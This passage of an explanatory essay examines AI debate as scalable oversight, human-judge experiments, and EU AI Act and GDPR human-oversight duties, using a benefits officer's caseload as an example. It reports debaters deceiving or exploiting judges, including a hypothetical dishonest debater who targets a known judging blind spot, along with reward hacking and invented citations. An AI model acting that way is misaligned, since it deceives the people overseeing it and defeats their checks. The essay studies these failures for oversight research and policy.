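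These proofs represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that the debaters and the judge can consult and whose answers define what is correct. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) likewise uses an oracle that gives each question one fixed answer. Such an oracle doesn't represent a person who refuses a receipt at nine in the morning and accepts the same one at five in the afternoon.

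Taking a majority vote among several judges can correct random mistakes. If each of five judges is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But extra judges don't help if they all tend to make the same mistake.

Suppose judges wrongly accept any private party as a business expense if the receipt says "team event", and such receipts make up 1% of the expense claims. Random checks would rarely reveal this weakness, but a dishonest Alice who had learned it in training could put all her false steps in those claims. Bob would find the false step every time and the debate would narrow to it as intended, but the judge would still rule for Alice.

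Fatigue could create errors of this kind, since tired people tend to err in the same direction, for example by accepting whatever reads smoothly. A short final question spares the judge from reading a long argument, but a judge who answers many such questions in a day can still tire. Successful training might make things worse, because if Alice became honest, nearly all of Bob's challenges would be baseless, and the prevalence effect suggests that judges would then be slower to recognise a valid one.

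In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Hilton and Irving try to strengthen debate against such mistakes. In the version they discuss, Alice can win only with an argument that would still hold if a small share, *ε*, of the human answers were wrong. The exact expense total would fail this test because one wrong answer changes it, but the claim that the company owes at least €400,000 might pass. A reader of the post asks how to measure *ε* for questions with no known answers. Testing judges on questions with known answers gives an estimate, but the judges may make more mistakes on the harder questions for which a company needs debate.

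### Experiments with human judges

Early experiments with debate had mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about a text. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with debaters who could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that people who judged debates between AI models were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help.

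Another influential study, by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022, found that people who chatted with an AI model answered questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts. On the general-knowledge questions, people did best when they never consulted the model, and each extra turn of conversation was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, which could explain part of this. But the pattern is also consistent with people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, which raises the score without catching any of the model's mistakes.

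Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. In the first, 192 people chatted with a model that was right 75% of the time on its own. They were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they also saw arguments for both possible answers. In the second, 106 freelancers had much more time. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online after seeing the model's answer. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions from the model that might help them check its answer.

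The list made no significant difference. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74%. The model was again right 75% of the time, so after about 16 hours of research each, people did no better than if they had accepted every answer. Their research made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did help somewhat in telling them apart. But many took the absence of contradicting evidence as confirmation, and one wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

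Experts thought that only 39% of the model's suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer, so a better list might have helped. Still, 20 minutes is more time than the Gemini rater had for her whole task.

Later debate experiments are more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% before a debate to 70.1% after it. The gain was about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics.

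*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate or took part in another procedure, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so a debate took two or three minutes to read.

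| Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain for single judges is statistically significant, but their accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing. Their final accuracy corresponds to 53 of 92 people, and the true rate could plausibly be from 47% to 68%. Part of the gain may therefore be due to a starting accuracy that was low by chance. Voting was more accurate than single judges, as expected if some of the judges' errors were unrelated. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before groups talked and 62.2% afterwards.

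Judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements. A company that kept only the high-confidence judgements would discard nearly three-quarters of the work it had paid for.

### Help that persuades

Hearing an argument can make a judge more or less accurate. In the COVID-19 experiment, accuracy among people with mainstream views fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after they listened to a single AI adviser. Debate is supposed to prevent this by letting the other side reply. This relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. Khan and colleagues found some support for that in 2024, because judges became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness.

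Carro and colleagues had AI models act as judges and discuss a case in groups. When the models in a group were identical, judges who were outnumbered gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The effect reversed in groups of different models, so it may reflect conformity more than the power of false arguments.

Training adds another risk because debaters learn from the judge's decisions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models with feedback from AI judges and found that debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly. Under one of its prompts, the judge must reject any solution that relies on an advanced outside result without proving it, since the model might cite results that don't exist. That rule would have caught some of the invented evidence that fooled raters in 2024. Carro and colleagues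 summarise other work in which debate training improved mathematical accuracy but debaters also learned to exploit the judge. No comparable training experiment has used human judges.

The human experiments also leave out most of what the theory depends on. In the proofs, the debaters narrow a long argument to one step, whereas in the experiments people read a few short speeches and chose an answer. Each of Carro's participants judged a single debate, so the results don't show how someone would judge after six hours of debates.

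Much of the evidence for debate also comes from comparing it with an adviser that is wrong half the time. Real models are right far more often, so a rater can do well by believing them. Recchia and colleagues therefore propose a harder comparison, with an adviser that is a leading model arguing for its own best answer. They knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with an oversight method than with such an adviser.

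## The European Union's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, which fall into two main groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets welfare benefits and recognising people by their faces. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. A coding agent that fixes bugs normally belongs to neither group.

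Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk, so an organisation can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by having an employee sign off every result.

### What providers and deployers must do

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a city a program that recommends decisions on housing benefit, the company is the provider and the city is the deployer.

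*Article 14*, the European Commission's online copy of the current text, sets out the provider's duties. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in some oversight measures, such as a stop button, and specify others for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and stop the system safely.

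Article 14 names automation bias but requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of it. Awareness is a weak remedy, since a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions can't prevent it. A provider might comply by putting a warning in the manual, but it would probably reduce the bias more by having the city's officer enter a decision before the program shows its recommendation.

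The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The city must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support. It must also monitor the system, stop using it if the city has reason to think it poses a serious risk, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs record when an officer opened and closed each case, an inspector could use them to find out how long the reviews took. But neither article requires anyone to measure how many of the system's errors the overseers catch.

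### Two people for each identification

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, such as a program that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

A second person should help, because matching strangers' faces is hard even for professionals. In a 2014 study by David White and colleagues, Australian passport officers wrongly accepted 14% of people who presented a photo of someone else. If two checkers each made that mistake 14% of the time and their errors were unrelated, both would accept a false match only 2% of the time. In practice their errors would overlap, because a lookalike's photo will fool most checkers. Article 14 doesn't specify whether "separately" means that the second person can't see the first one's answer.

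The rule also doubles the number of checks. Suppose a security company gets 200 matches a day and has 400 minutes of staff time to check them, or two minutes per match. If two people must check each match and the company adds no staff, each check can last only one minute, and two one-minute checks may be no better than a single two-minute check.

National or EU lawmakers can also exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from the second check if they consider it disproportionate. These authorities have some of the strongest reasons to use such systems, and a false match by one of them can lead to an arrest.

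### No limit on cases, minutes or hours

Neither article sets a maximum number of cases per overseer, a minimum time per case, or a maximum working time. By contrast, control-room engineers have numerical limits for alarms, and EU law requires lorry drivers to take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving. The EU's general rules on working time cover overseers who are employees, but these require a break only when the working day is longer than six hours, and vigilance declines much sooner.

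A single checking time would not suit a law that covers both exam marking and asylum claims, since five minutes might be generous for an exam and far too short for an asylum claim. But the law could have required each deployer to measure how long a proper check takes and to employ enough people to do it.

A court could still find that an impossible caseload breaks the law. An officer with no time to read the files arguably lacks the "necessary support", and the system is not being "effectively overseen". The city could reply that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures. The provider could settle the matter by stating a maximum caseload in its instructions, which the city would have to follow, but it might then lose the sale to a rival that set no limit.

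The details may come from a technical standard. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow the standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from Germany's standards body, DIN. DIN describes the draft as containing requirements and guidance for every sector, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A standard this general is more likely to tell providers how to work out a suitable caseload than to give a number.

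Few of the people these systems assess will have read the draft, which DIN sells for 105.20 euros or more. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho calls for more openness about how such standards are made.

### When the duties begin

The duties were originally due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed them, partly because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the first two dates in the table.

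| System | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system for a use in Annex III, such as welfare benefits or hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| New AI in a product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Any other older system | Only if its design changes significantly |

A system counts as older if the provider sold or put into service the first unit of that model before the new rules began. The provider can keep selling the model afterwards, as long as its design doesn't change. An employer could therefore buy an older hiring program in 2029 and have no duty under the Act to oversee it.

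The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Article 26 separately requires overseers to have the necessary training. The European Parliament and Council also required the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which could explain whether "necessary support" includes enough time.

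### A benefits officer with 60 cases a day

In 2024, Sarah Sterz, Markus Langer and colleagues proposed a test of whether a person can oversee an AI system effectively. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) restates it as four conditions. An overseer needs access to the relevant facts, the power to change the outcome, self-control, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly. Self-control here means being fully in charge of one's own actions, which fatigue and intoxication impair.

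An officer in the city's benefits department might have to decide 60 cases a day with the program's help. If she has six and a half hours for them, she can spend six and a half minutes on each. A proper check takes 15 minutes, because she has to read the file and compare the applicant's payslips with the program's calculation.

| Condition | Closest wording in the AI Act | The officer's position |
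|---|---|---|
| Access to the facts | Overseers can understand the system and interpret its output | She can open every file but has time to read fewer than half |
| Power to change the outcome | Overseers have authority and can override the system | She can overrule the program, but has to spend ten more minutes explaining why |
| Self-control | Perhaps "necessary support" | By late afternoon she is too tired to concentrate |
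| Fitting intentions | None | She wants to be fair, but her manager rates her on the number of cases she closes |

The city could truthfully state that its officer is competent, trained and authorised to overrule the program, but the quota still undermines all four conditions. The Act has no clear wording for two of them. A lower quota would solve only part of the problem, because an officer who had slept badly or been drinking at lunch would lack self-control even with ten cases a day.

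Suppose the program gets 5% of cases wrong, which is 3 of the 60, and the officer catches 80% of the errors in files she checks properly. She has time for 26 proper checks. If she picks those files at random and approves the rest unread, she will catch about one of the three errors. The city would need more than twice as many officers to check every file properly.

The city could instead decide which cases matter most. If the program recommends refusing 20 applicants, the officer can check all 20 in five hours and spend the remaining 90 minutes on 6 of the 40 approvals. Everyone the program would refuse then gets a proper review, and the sample gives the city some idea of how often the program approves people who don't qualify. But the city should admit that the other 34 approvals go through without a human check.

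If the city doesn't choose which cases to check, its officers will, and not always for good reasons. Faas and colleagues had small groups of psychologists and computer scientists oversee an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this frustrating and ineffective. Some preferred to concentrate on borderline grades, which is sensible, while others chose tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark.

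The four conditions also affect who deserves the blame. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, include a summary of the theory by two of its authors. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. It follows that an officer who means well but cannot be effective, because her employer gave her an impossible quota, is not morally responsible for the errors she misses. (Someone who came to work drunk might still be responsible for that.)

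The theory describes what an overseer needs, but it can't predict how many errors she will catch. Even a rested, well-informed and conscientious radiologist misses some cancers. The phrase "if and only if" also suggests a clear cutoff, but attention fades gradually, so an employer would still have to decide how much fatigue is acceptable.

### When a review counts under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies to the benefits officer. Unless an exception applies, it bars organisations from making decisions with legal or similarly serious effects by automated processing alone. European data protection authorities have advised since 2018 that, to avoid this rule, a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a token gesture is not enough.

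In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it to decide whether to grant a loan. By the same reasoning, if the officer accepts almost every recommendation from the program without reading it, a court might treat the recommendations themselves as automated decisions. The city would then need a law that permits automated decisions and protects applicants.

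The Dutch data protection authority addressed workload more directly in 2025, when it consulted the public on guidance about meaningful human intervention and recognised that time pressure can affect a reviewer's decision. The officer's quota is therefore relevant to whether her review counts as meaningful, but organisations still have to work out for themselves how long a case needs.

### Whether the duty protects anyone

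Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that duties like this one mistakenly assume people can notice when an algorithm is wrong and correct it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded from the evidence that people can't do this reliably.

Green's second objection is that the promise of human oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial program's prediction of whether a defendant would reoffend, even though the defendant had objected that the company kept its method secret. The court required written warnings about the program's limitations and ruled that the prediction must not determine the sentence, so it relied on judges to give the prediction the right weight. When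 such a system does harm, the person overseeing it can also take the blame for a fault they had little chance of catching.

Green would require a public agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it.

Faas and colleagues point out that human oversight lets a person step in when the system fails, keeps someone accountable and preserves human judgement in decisions about people's lives. For instance, an officer can listen to an applicant whose circumstances don't fit the program's categories. Langer and colleagues treat oversight as one protection among several, which organisations should test and improve over time. The AI Act similarly combines oversight with requirements that providers manage risks and make their systems accurate,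 and Article 14 is meant in particular for the risks that remain despite those measures.

Whether the duty helps people depends largely on whether the city would use the program without it. If it would, an overworked officer who catches one error in three is better than nobody. But if the city council approved the program only because an officer would check every case, the duty helped bring in a system that wrongs two people a day.

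Green's demand for evidence is compatible with keeping the duty, and it is possible to meet. The Swedish breast screening trial tested a form of oversight before hospitals adopted it widely, and a city could run a much smaller test before it introduced the program. It could mix wrong recommendations into old cases, have its officers review them for a full day at the planned pace, and count how many of the wrong recommendations they catch.
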